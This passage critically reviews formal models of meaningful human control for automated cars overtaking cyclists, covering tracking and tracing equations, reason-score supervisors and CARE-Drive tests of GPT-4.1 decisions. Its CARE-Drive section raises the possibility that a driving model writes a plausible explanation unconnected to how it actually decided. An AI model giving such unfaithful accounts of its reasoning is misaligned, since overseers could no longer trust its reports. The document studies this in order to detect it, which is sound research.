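Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, do this for a single situation. A highly automated car catches up with a cyclist on a city street with traffic in both directions. There is just enough room to pass, and the car has to decide when to do so. Their starting point is

Control = Tracking + Tracing.

Tracking is in turn the sum of two reason scores, numbers that express how well the car's behaviour satisfies a reason:

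Tracking = S + D.

S is the score for safety, the general human wish not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. D is the score for duration, the driver's wish for a short journey. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the car meets all operational reasons, and they leave out laws, norms and values as too complex to quantify. The equation therefore omits most of the upper part of the proximity scale, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had added to Michon's account.

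They also label safety a tactical reason and duration a strategic one. Under the policy that gave distant reasons priority, strategic reasons override tactical ones, so the driver's hurry would override the cyclist's safety. Nobody intends that, so either the label is wrong, because not endangering people looks like one of the most distant reasons there are, or proximity is the wrong basis for priority.

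The safety score depends on the car's speed v, its sideways distance g from the cyclist, and its distance m from the centre line:

S = [log(a₁g/v) + log(a₂m/v)] / b, cut off below 0 and above 1.

The score rises with room and falls with speed. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because an extra ten centimetres matters much more when the car is very close than when it is far away. They set a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 5, but the printed formula does not work with these values. Their lane has 1.2 m of free width, so at 12 m/s both fractions are below 0.1, both logarithms are negative and the safety score is always 0. Even in the middle of the 1.2 m, the car would score above 0 only at speeds below 0.6 m/s, which is too slow to catch the cyclist. The car in their simulation does overtake, so the program must have scaled the formula differently. The examples below set S directly.

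The duration score depends on the time T the car needs to get past the cyclist, including any waiting, and on how close its speed is to the desired speed v₀:

D = c₁/T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁)(v₀ − |v − v₀|)/v₀.

Calvert and Mecacci set c = 3 and c₁ = 0.8. If we read c as the order of the root, a car travelling at its desired speed has D = 0.8/∛T + 0.2. D is then 0.90 if the car passes in 1.5 seconds, 0.60 if it takes 8 seconds, and 0.40 if it takes a minute.

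For tracing, they multiply knowledge by capacity:

Tracing = K × C.

Knowledge grows with k, the number of encounters with cyclists so far:

K = d₁ + (1 − 1/kʰ)(1 − d₁).

K starts at d₁ = 0.4 and approaches 1 with repeated encounters. The exponent h sets how fast K rises, but the paper does not give its value. With h = 1, K is 0.7 after two encounters and 0.94 after ten.

Capacity depends on the share f of encounters that went badly:

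C = d₂ + (1 − qf)(1 − d₂), with d₂ = 0.5 and q = 2.

With these values, C = 1 − f, so capacity ranges from 1 for a car that has never had a bad encounter to 0 for a car that has had only bad ones. The score can fall below d₂, although Calvert and Mecacci describe d₂ as a base level.

### When the car decides to overtake

The car overtakes when safety, weighted by tracing, outweighs duration:

2 × K × C × S > D.

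Calvert and Mecacci explain that the 2 only balances the numbers and has no physical meaning. D measures how well the wish for a short journey is being *satisfied*, so it falls while the car waits behind the cyclist. This makes the right-hand side smaller and overtaking easier to justify.

Suppose a car with a safety score of 0.6 meets its first cyclist. Its knowledge is 0.4 and its capacity is 1, so the left-hand side is 2 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it overtook at once, D would be 0.90, which is above 0.48, so it waits about 23 seconds until D drops below 0.48 and then overtakes. After ten encounters, one of which went badly, the same car has a knowledge of 0.94 and a capacity of 0.9. The left-hand side is now 1.02, so it overtakes immediately.

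Dividing D by 2KC gives the lowest safety score at which each car will go.

| Time to pass, including waiting | Duration score | Safety score needed, first encounter | Safety score needed, after ten encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.90 | 1.12 (impossible) | 0.53 |
| 8 s | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 27 s | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 60 s | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The car therefore accepts less and less safety the longer it is stuck, like an impatient driver. But the cyclist's reason for wanting room does not get weaker because a driver has been waiting behind them. A fixed minimum for S would prevent this. A later model works in that way, making a car replan when a reason score falls below a threshold.

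Experience also makes the car less cautious, even when the experience is bad. Suppose five of its ten encounters went badly. Its capacity falls to 0.5, but its knowledge has risen to 0.94, so its tracing score is 0.47. That is higher than the 0.4 it started with, so the car will accept a lower safety score than it did at first. Calvert and Mecacci include one correction, which adds a centimetre to the car's target distance after each bad encounter, or five centimetres in this example.

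### The simulation

Calvert and Mecacci ran 200 encounters. Each lasted up to 600 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the car had a minute to pass. The cyclist rode at 4 m/s and swayed from side to side along a sine curve with some random movement added. The car's desired speed was 12 m/s. At each step, the car chose the distance and speed that maximised tracking. Tracing did not affect this choice because it changes only between encounters.

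Once the car decided to overtake, it carried on regardless of what the cyclist did. It needed to gain about 12 metres on the cyclist, which took 1.5 seconds at a speed difference of 8 m/s. If the cyclist swerved into its path during that time, the program recorded a bad experience, meaning that the distance between them had shrunk to zero. A real car would then have hit the cyclist unless it took some further measure.

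As the encounters went on, bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner, and the total control score rose. For all acceptable parameter values, the car kept to its desired speed of 12 m/s and changed only its sideways distance from the cyclist.

This is evidence that a program can calculate these quantities and use them to choose a manoeuvre, but it is weak evidence that the car came under more human control. Calvert and Mecacci did not compare the car with any other method, arguing that such a comparison would not be valid, so we cannot tell whether an ordinary controller with a safety margin would have done as well or better. Part of the rise in the score is also built into the scoring. In the example above, the beginner overtakes with a total of 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.40 = 1.48, and the experienced car with 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.35. The cyclist, the gap and the speed are the same, so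 the whole increase comes from the encounter counter, which raises tracing directly and raises duration by making the car overtake sooner.

The simulated car also fails a counterfactual test. It would have waited if the cyclist had swerved before the decision, but it does not respond if the cyclist swerves half a second afterwards. The weapon without a radio link in the previous section had the same defect, because it tracked its commander's reasons only until launch. A car could easily avoid this by repeating the calculation every tenth of a second during the manoeuvre and braking or pulling back if the result changed.

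Calvert and Mecacci call their choice to add tracking and tracing rather than multiply them, and to weight the two equally, "arbitrary". They say there is no evidence for or against it, and that much the same holds for how they combine the reasons. They invite others to propose better formulas. They also hold that nobody can establish a maximum for meaningful human control, so a score makes most sense in comparisons, for example between a system now and the same system earlier. However, the encounter counter distorts comparisons over time.

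### Sum, product or minimum

The sum is the least defensible of these choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended a system to meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio repeat that the two "should be jointly satisfied". In a sum, a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other. A car that satisfied people's reasons almost perfectly (1.9) while nobody understood it or felt answerable for it (0) would score 1.9, higher than the 1.8 for a car with moderate tracking (1.0) and good tracing (0.8).

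Tracking also counts for more than tracing despite their equal weights, because it is the sum of two scores and can reach about 1.9, while tracing cannot exceed 1. Adding a third reason, such as passenger comfort, would raise the maximum for tracking further and make tracing matter even less.

Calvert and Mecacci explain why a product is better, but only for the parts of tracing. They multiply knowledge by capacity because neither is relevant without the other. A driver who cannot move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive. The same argument applies to tracking and tracing themselves. If nobody can properly answer for a car, its good behaviour does not make up for that, and if the car does not respond to anyone's reasons, it doesn't help that an engineer understands it perfectly. The overtaking rule already multiplies tracing by safety, so a car with a tracing score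 of 0 would never overtake.

The table compares the options for four invented cars, with both conditions scored from 0 to 1. It uses the average instead of the sum.

| Car | Tracking | Tracing | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves perfectly, nobody understands it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Mediocre on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Behaves well, people barely understand it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
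| Fairly good on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

The average is the same for the first and second cars, and for the third and fourth. The product gives the first car 0, as it should, but above 0 high scores can still partly offset low ones, and the third car ranks slightly ahead of the second. The product also shrinks as components are added. Five components at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, so assessing the same car in more detail gives it a lower score.

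Only the minimum rules out compensation altogether. But improving the stronger condition does not raise the minimum, so a carmaker who wanted to raise the third car's score would have no reason to work on its driving. The minimum also assumes that 0.6 for tracking is equivalent to 0.6 for tracing, which nobody has shown. Ranking cars by the product does not require this assumption, since doubling every tracing score would leave the order unchanged.

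The minimum is the best of the three totals for combining necessary conditions, but there is little need to combine them. A regulator can tell what is wrong with the third car from "tracking 0.9, tracing 0.3", but not from any of the totals.

The Delft group has used a minimum elsewhere, in the "evaluation cascade" for tracing that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. Assessors give each person involved a score of up to 5 on four aspects: the exercise of operational control, the involvement of a human, the ability to understand and use the system, and the ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it. They take the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of these four becomes the final score. A dual-mode car scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2. An average would have given 3.25 and obscured the two low scores.

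The cascade can miss a responsibility gap because it takes the highest score for each aspect separately. Suppose that the weapon programmers from the first section score 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while their commanders score 1 for understanding and 5 for responsibility. The highest score on each aspect is 5, so the cascade finds no problem. Assessors can avoid this by first taking each person's lowest score and then choosing the highest of those. Both groups then get 1, so the final score is 1. The order matters because tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding.

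### Whose knowledge?

Tracing is a condition on people, but k counts the *car's* encounters with cyclists, which is a more serious fault in the tracing equations than the choice between a sum and a product. Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge of the "vehicle/driver" without distinguishing the two. If a car met 200 cyclists with nobody on board and nobody at the company reading the logs, its knowledge score would still rise from 0.4 to almost 1. The score would start at 0.4 even if nobody had ever understood the car.

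The sign may even be wrong, since human knowledge of the car could fall as k rises. Santoni de Sio and colleagues recount that Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 because machines that learn become harder for people to predict and control. If the car changes its behaviour with every cyclist it meets, an engineer who understood it on the first day may understand it less after 200 encounters, unless somebody keeps studying what it has learned.

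Capacity has a similar problem because it depends only on how often overtaking went well. A careless car that met only steady cyclists would score the same as a careful one, and neither score shows whether a person could have intervened. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) reports from driving-simulator experiments that behavioural measurements can capture some aspects of tracking but are not enough to establish tracing.

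The formula leaves out the second half of the tracing condition because Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role. In effect, they multiply K × C by a third factor that is always 1. This is a large assumption, because many of the hard cases depend on that factor. The programmers who thought that moral decisions were the military's business would score 1 on it, and so would a driver who believed that a car on "Autopilot" was the manufacturer's responsibility.

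Repairing the formula on paper is fairly easy. For each person i involved in the car's design or use, let Kᵢ be their own knowledge of the car, Cᵢ their ability to act on it, and Aᵢ their awareness of being answerable. Then

Tracing = the highest value, over all persons i, of min(Kᵢ, Cᵢ, Aᵢ).

An encounter raises Kᵢ only if that person learns something from it, and a software update lowers Kᵢ until they understand the change. A car that nobody understands scores 0, however many cyclists it has passed. The three quantities are hard to measure because doing so requires interviews, tests of understanding and records of who read which report. A car's computer cannot take these measurements while the car waits behind a cyclist. Tracking can be part of a controller that runs ten times a second, but tracing belongs in an assessment that people carry out before the car goes on the road and repeat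 when the car or its users change.

### Near and distant updating

Calvert's later work with Johnsen and George, *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (2023), widens the feedback loop from a single manoeuvre to the organisations around the car. The driving software and the driver are at its centre, and both learn from what happens on the road. When an encounter goes wrong, the manufacturer and the public also hear about it. The public may press the government, which may then make new rules for manufacturers or drivers.

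The loop can improve control in two ways. *Implicit proximal updating* is learning on the road, as when a driver or the software keeps a greater distance after a near miss. *Explicit distal updating* is a deliberate change from outside, such as a software update, a recall or a training course.

Two cases from 2021 illustrate the distant kind. Tesla let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were meant for passengers, but drivers could play them too. After press reports, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation, and within about a week Tesla had locked the games in moving cars. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes during driving, reported itself to the regulator and recalled the cars. Both companies removed a distraction, but the feedback reached Tesla through the press and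 the regulator.

Calvert and colleagues also treat training as an update to the driver. In an experiment they cite, drivers who had only read the manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to give the road their full attention when they needed to. Training the driver is much closer to what tracing requires than an encounter counter is, because a person learns something.

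Their one equation concerns the car's designers, who should make the reasons built into the car approximate human reasons with a safety buffer b:

Reasons(car) → Reasons(human) + b.

The buffer may be extra time for the driver to take over, or a request for confirmation. Both are sensible precautions, but one cannot add seconds or a request to a reason, so the formula is a design principle written in mathematical notation. An engineer could make it precise for one quantity at a time. For instance, if cyclists want 1.5 m of room and the sensors may be wrong by 0.2 m, the car should aim for 1.7 m.

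*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) generalises the loop to any autonomous system. The framework separates what the user learns from experience, what the system learns, user training and system updates, and it adds remote supervisors and backup systems in case the normal arrangement fails. Designers should ask how each of these people and organisations can influence the system, and whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so.

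This repairs some of the faults in the 2020 equations. Separating the user's learning from the system's removes the worst confusion about knowledge, although Calvert still counts the system's learning as a way to increase meaningful human control, even if no one understands what it has learned. Tracing again explicitly includes awareness of one's role. The framework also includes laws and social norms, which the cyclist model left out.

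Calvert makes all of these repairs in words and proposes no equation to replace the sum. He gives no scale for awareness and no rule for combining the contributions of a driver, a remote supervisor and a regulator, and he puts the technical detail of tracking outside the framework's scope. A design team could use the framework to discover that nobody is responsible for training the users, but not to calculate whether a car should overtake a cyclist or whether last month's update increased or reduced human control over the car.

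## Reason scores that make an automated car replan

Under Calvert and Mecacci's rule, a car accepts less safety the longer it waits to overtake a cyclist. A separate minimum for each person's reasons would prevent this. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) set such minimums for the same manoeuvre. They score the car's behaviour from the standpoints of a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver, and the car looks for a new path when any of the three scores falls below its minimum.

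### Planner, controller and supervisor

The software has three layers. The top one is a path planner, which Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025), in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*, describe in detail. It builds a path out of short arcs, each of which the car could drive with the steering wheel held still. A standard search algorithm called A* always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to come. In the original planner, the search rejects any arc that enters an area closed by traffic rules, as if there were a wall there. Suryana and colleagues make the ban a cost instead:

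path cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × roughness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × use of forbidden areas.

Normally w₄ is so large that the planner keeps out of the oncoming lane.

A model predictive controller then drives the car along the path. Many times a second, it uses a model of the car to predict its motion over the next few moments, calculates the accelerations and steering angles that would keep it closest to the path, applies the first of them and starts again.

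The third layer is the supervisor, which calculates the reason scores at every time step. If the lowest score is below its threshold, the supervisor triggers replanning. The planner can then temporarily reduce w₄, which lowers the penalty on a path through the oncoming lane enough for the planner to choose it.

### The reason constraint

Suryana and colleagues first write the whole task as one optimisation problem. The car should choose the accelerations and steering angles u₀, u₁, …, u_T−1 that minimise the total driving cost Σ J(xₜ, uₜ), subject to

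- xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ): the car's state x (its position, speed and heading) changes as the model of the car predicts;
- xₜ ∈ X_safe: the car avoids collisions and other hazards;
- uₜ ∈ U: acceleration and steering stay within the car's limits;
- Rᵢ(xₜ, uₜ) ≥ τᵢ for every party i: no one's reason score R falls below its threshold τ.

The threshold τ is 0.7 for all three parties. Every score has to reach it, so a high score for the driver cannot offset a low score for the cyclist, as it could if the scores were summed.

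However, the controller they built leaves out the last constraint. It minimises deviations from the path and abrupt control movements while staying within the car's limits. The reason scores affect the car only through the supervisor, which intervenes after a score has fallen too low. Suryana's dissertation, which reprints this work, proposes that future research build reasons into the planner as constraints.

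### The three scores

Each score is 1 until the car passes a limit, then declines exponentially at a rate set by a constant, which is 0.2 in every formula.

The policymaker wants cars to keep to their lane. Let d be the car's distance in metres from the centre line, counted as negative in the oncoming lane. Then

R(policymaker) = 1 if d > 0, and e^(0.2d) otherwise.

The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Let g be the distance in metres between the car and the cyclist, and t₈ the total time in seconds that the car has spent within 8 m. The cyclist's score is safety × comfort, where

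safety = 1 if g > 8, and e^(−0.2(8 − g)) otherwise;

comfort = 1 if g > 8 or t₈ < 5, and e^(−0.2(t₈ − 5)) otherwise.

The paper prints the safety formula with the sign reversed, which would give a car 3 m away a score of 2.7 on a scale that ends at 1. A companion paper has the correct sign.

The driver wants to arrive quickly. With t₁₂ as the total time within 12 m of the cyclist,

R(driver) = 1 if g > 12 or t₁₂ < 10, and e^(−0.2(t₁₂ − 10)) otherwise.

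Suppose the car has followed 6 m behind the cyclist for 8 seconds. It is 2 m too close, so safety is e^(−0.4) = 0.67. It has also been close for 3 seconds longer than the cyclist tolerates, so comfort is e^(−0.6) = 0.55. The cyclist's score is 0.67 × 0.55 = 0.37, and the supervisor orders a new path. The driver's and policymaker's scores are still 1.

Because e^(−0.2 × 1.78) = 0.7, each decline reaches the threshold 1.78 metres or seconds past its limit.

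| Party and variable | Score starts to fall | Score drops below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker, lane position | At the centre line | 1.8 m into the oncoming lane |
| Cyclist, distance | Closer than 8 m | Closer than 6.2 m |
| Cyclist, time within 8 m | After 5 s | After 6.8 s |
| Driver, time within 12 m | After 10 s | After 11.8 s |

Suryana and colleagues base the limits on studies of cyclists and drivers, and say that engineers can adjust the constants. But with the constant set at 0.2 for both metres and seconds, the first metre into the oncoming lane lowers the policymaker's score exactly as much as the first second of waiting beyond the limit lowers the driver's.

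The policymaker's threshold is also very lenient. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car driving along the middle of the oncoming lane would have its midpoint 1.75 m from the centre line and a policymaker's score of 0.705. The supervisor would not intervene on the policymaker's behalf, however long the car stayed there.

### With and without the supervisor

Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road, first with only the planner and controller. The car braked when it got too close, accelerated when the gap widened, and reached its goal after 35 seconds without overtaking. The policymaker's score stayed at 1. The driver's score began to fall after ten seconds and was almost zero by the end. The cyclist's score rose and fell with the gap, but declined overall as the car spent more time following closely.

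With the supervisor, the car behaved the same way for the first 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than the formula implies, the driver's score fell below 0.7 and the planner produced a path through the left lane. The car passed the cyclist, returned to its own lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's score dropped while the car was over the line. By the formula, it would be 0.82 with the car one metre over and 0.74 at 1.5 metres. The cyclist's score also dropped during the pass, and all three scores were back at 1 once the car was back in its lane.

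The thresholds are easy to check while the car is driving, because the scores depend only on positions and elapsed times. The lowest score also shows whose reason was not satisfied. If a cyclist complained about the manoeuvre, an investigator could see from the log that the car had crossed the line because the driver's waiting time had reached the ten-second limit, and could ask who had set that limit.

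The simulation is weaker evidence that the scores improved the decision. A timer that opened the left lane after the car had spent 11.8 seconds close behind a cyclist would have done as much as the supervisor did here. Suryana and colleagues did not test the supervisor against such a timer, or in traffic where several reasons fail at different moments.

The minimum did not protect the cyclist either. When a car passes with 1.5 m of room, the cyclist's score is at most 0.27, so the manoeuvre relieves the driver but puts the cyclist's score below its threshold. If applied strictly, the rule would then require another new path in the middle of overtaking. Suryana acknowledges that engineers still need to examine whether the controller remains stable when the supervisor intervenes repeatedly.

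### Ranking the possible paths

The supervisor can order a new path, but it has no method for choosing between the alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose one in the companion paper. For each candidate path T, they average each party's score over all time steps to get F₁, F₂ and F₃. The total is

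S(T) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃),

where the weights w express how much each party counts and add up to 1. The factor B is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone:

B = [1 − √(mean of (wᵢ − ⅓)²) ÷ √(⅓² + ⅓² + ⅓²)] × (smallest wᵢ ÷ ⅓).

B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is 0. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40. The paper reports 0.487, which is the result if one forgets to divide by the second square root.

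A more serious problem is that B depends only on the weights. It multiplies every candidate path's total by the same number, so it can't change which path the car chooses. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, B shrinks all the totals but keeps them in the same order. A regulator could still use B to spot lopsided weights, but it doesn't make the car's choice fairer.

The test scenario comes from a real case in which Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line, while a human driver overtook illegally. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a 7-metre-wide road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

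With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight put the large-gap pass first, and giving the policymaker more weight put staying behind first. Where the top options scored almost equally, a slight change in the weights could change which came first. Suryana and colleagues say they are revealing a tension between the parties' reasons, not endorsing the illegal manoeuvre.

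When the method weights everyone's scores equally, it recommends the narrowest pass, which should worry a safety engineer. The shape of the cyclist's score probably explains much of this result. If the 8-metre limit from the supervision paper applies here too, a car that touches the cyclist has a safety score of 0.20, and one that leaves 1.5 m has 0.27. Moving the car two metres further left, which widens the gap from 1 m to 3 m, raises the cyclist's safety score from 0.25 to 0.37. If the car was already half a metre over the line, the same move lowers the policymaker's score from 0.90 to 0.61, so with equal weights the total falls.

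The exponential curve is steepest at the 8-metre limit and flattest when the car is about to hit the cyclist. Calvert and Mecacci's logarithm has the opposite shape, which is more sensible. Suryana explains that the exponential was chosen for conceptual clarity and still needs calibration against experimental data.

The weighted sum also lets high scores offset low ones, which the thresholds were supposed to prevent. A candidate path can rank first even if the cyclist's score is far below 0.7. A safer procedure would discard every path that breaks a threshold and rank only the rest, but sometimes no paths would be left.

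### When no path satisfies everyone

Suppose an engineer adds the missing reason constraint to the controller and uses it on the 7-metre road. A car cannot pass a cyclist there with 6.2 m between them, so every overtaking path violates the cyclist's constraint. Following within 12 m violates the driver's constraint after 11.8 seconds. But the car can keep all three scores at 1 by staying 13 m behind the cyclist, even if it travels at 5 km/h for an hour. The driver's score depends on the car's distance from the cyclist and not on its speed, so it doesn't reflect the driver's actual reason, which is to arrive quickly.

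The engineer could fix this by making the driver's score fall whenever the car is much slower than it could be. The reasons would then conflict outright, since passing would fail the cyclist and following at any distance would eventually fail the driver. Engineers call such a problem infeasible. According to *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), a predictive controller with hard constraints cannot produce any control input when its problem is infeasible, so another controller has to take over.

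The usual remedy is to soften the constraints, so that the controller may break them at a price. The reason constraint would become

Rᵢ ≥ 0.7 − sᵢ, with sᵢ ≥ 0,

and the driving cost would include an extra p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃. The slack sᵢ is the amount by which party i's score falls short, and pᵢ is the price of that shortfall. A conflict between reasons would then no longer leave the controller without a solution. The slack is also informative, because it shows how far each party's reason had to give way. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025) uses slack in a similar way to identify targets that a controller cannot meet from its current state.

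Designers can also rank the constraints instead of assigning penalties for violating them. In *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025), the controller drops the lowest-priority constraints first, and more important ones only if there is still no solution. On the 7-metre road, dropping the driver's constraint would keep the car behind the cyclist, and dropping the cyclist's would let it pass. Dropping only the policymaker's would not help, because there would still be too little room.

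Control theory can implement any of these rankings, but it gives no basis for choosing among them. The same is true of the thresholds. Suryana and colleagues discuss them mainly as a technical trade-off, in which a low threshold delays intervention and a high one causes too much replanning. But the threshold also determines how soon a driver's impatience justifies crossing a solid line. At 0.7 this happens after 11.8 seconds, whereas it would take 13.5 seconds at 0.5 and 10.5 at 0.9.

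Choosing which parties get a score is also a moral decision. People in oncoming cars and drivers queuing behind have no score of their own. The safety constraint should prevent a collision with an oncoming car, but the scores would not reflect how frightened its occupants were. One formula may also not fit every party that does have a score. Suryana and colleagues note that a police officer may regard compliance as yes or no, in which case any crossing of the line should score 0.

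They suggest that regulators could use the ranking when approving new cars, without access to the manufacturer's source code. Suryana's dissertation is more cautious and concludes that the results do not yet support direct regulatory use, because setting thresholds, selecting and weighting reasons, and interpreting the scores all require normative judgement.

### Fitting a reason and responding to it

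A high score shows that the car's behaviour fits a reason, but tracking requires that the behaviour would change if the reason did. The policymaker's score was 1 throughout the simulation without the supervisor. A car with no traffic rules in its software would have had the same score if it stayed in its lane only because it could not plan an overtaking manoeuvre.

The supervisor makes the car more responsive, since a low score leads to a new path. But the score changes with the car's position and the passing of time, while the people's reasons are fixed in advance. The driver's patience is always set at ten seconds, so the car crosses the line after 11.8 seconds whether the driver is enjoying the view and would rather not break the law or a passenger urgently needs a hospital. To track the driver's reason, the car would need an input that changes with it, such as a request or a setting,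 and a tester would have to vary that input while keeping the road, the cyclist and the elapsed time the same.

Both frameworks also need a path or a movement to score. Suryana and colleagues expect the ranking to work with learned planners that go directly from sensor data to driving, which is plausible if the planner outputs several candidate paths. But some driving models only recommend an action, such as "overtake", and explain it. In *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers and their co-authors acknowledge that the 2025 methods depend on intermediate steps that such models do not expose.

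## Testing whether a driving model's decisions respond to stated reasons

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. If it only recommends and explains a manoeuvre, it produces no planned path to assess or constrain with the reason scores from the previous section.

A driving model's explanation often mentions safety, the law or the cyclist's comfort, but the model can reach its decision in some other way and then write a plausible justification. Training may encourage this. Some driving models learn from explanations that people wrote after watching recorded drives, so they learn what a good explanation sounds like, whether or not it influences the driving. CARE-Drive, which Suryana and colleagues published in February 2026, therefore treats the model as a black box, changing its inputs and counting how often its decision changes.

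### Eighteen experts and thirteen reasons

The reasons in CARE-Drive come from an earlier interview study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories: safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, the environment, social legitimacy, fairness, local norms, public acceptance, interaction with other road users, the driver's vigilance, continuous control of the vehicle, and handing control back to the driver. Many interviewees mentioned safety, but only one mentioned the environment and only one mentioned continuous control.

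The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist who was riding at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting, the opposite lane was empty, and a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it. CARE-Drive treats "overtake" as the correct decision because a clear majority of the experts recommended it.

The 2025 preprint of the interviews supports a weaker claim. The interviewers asked what the people in the scene *would* do next, and only some experts went on to say what the car *should* do. The preprint identifies six who favoured overtaking and one, the only legal specialist, who favoured staying behind. Those six are most of the seven who stated a preference, but only a third of the 18 experts. The experts also drew opposite conclusions from concern for safety. One expected the car to stay behind, while another thought holding up the traffic would be dangerous.

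### Stage 1: choosing a model and a prompt

CARE-Drive compares two decisions by the same model f:

- D₀ = f(S, ∅, T, L), without stated reasons;
- D_R = f(S, R, T, L), with stated reasons R.

S is the scene, given as a picture and a written description. T is the prompt's instruction on how to think, and L is the permitted length of the model's explanation. R always contains all 13 reasons and a rule that avoiding physical harm comes first, while the others, including legality, must be weighed against each other. The model's answers vary from run to run, so Suryana and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times.

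The experiment used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano. Each model either answered directly, reasoned step by step ("chain of thought"), or worked through the benefits and risks of both options ("tree of thought"). In the test scene, there was no other traffic and the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds, long enough to make the cyclist uncomfortable and the driver impatient.

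Without stated reasons, every model stayed behind the cyclist in every run. With them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs when it answered directly, and in all 30 with either chain of thought or tree of thought. GPT-4.1 mini overtook in 15 runs when it answered directly, 28 with chain of thought and 25 with tree of thought. The figures for GPT-4.1 nano were 0, 8 and 11.

Suryana and colleagues then compared the two ways of reasoning in three scenes, using only GPT-4.1 and always stating the reasons.

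| Scene | Way of reasoning | Overtakes, unlimited explanation | Overtakes, a few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | Chain of thought | 15 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| No other traffic | Tree of thought | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Oncoming car | Chain of thought | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Oncoming car | Tree of thought | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Car behind | Chain of thought | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
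| Car behind | Tree of thought | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

They chose tree of thought, largely because it overtook in 28 of 30 runs with a car approaching, which they counted as agreement with the experts. But the experts had been looking at an empty lane, so their recommendation does not cover this scene. Overtaking was not necessarily reckless, because the time to collision was 8.5 seconds, and human drivers leave about 3.3 seconds on average when they pass a cyclist with traffic approaching. But an approaching car is a reason against pulling out, and with long explanations the chosen configuration overtook at least as often when a car was approaching as when none was.

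### Stage 2: changing the situation

The second stage keeps GPT-4.1, tree of thought, the 13 reasons and the picture of an oncoming car. It varies the time to collision (five values from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), whether a car is waiting behind, whether the passenger is in a hurry, how long the car has followed the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds), and the length of the explanation. This gives 120 conditions (5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2), each run 30 times, for a total of 3,600 decisions.

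Suryana and colleagues summarised these with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of overtaking. If p is the probability of overtaking, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015 × time to collision + 1.330 × car behind − 0.872 × hurry − 0.049 × following time − 4.184 × short explanation.

The two times run from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), and the other factors are either 0 or 1. When all the factors are 0, p is 12.4%. The table shows the effect of changing one factor from 0 to 1.

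| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 s | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car waiting behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following time from 12 to 24 s | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The model responded to the time to collision as it should, overtaking far more often when it had more room. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, although hurry is a reason to overtake if it is a reason for anything.

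Changing the following time made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test. Suryana and colleagues assume that cyclists become uncomfortable after 10 seconds and drivers impatient after 15. All three times tested were longer than 10 seconds, so the experiment could not show whether the model responds to the cyclist's discomfort. Adding a following time of 3 seconds would have tested this.

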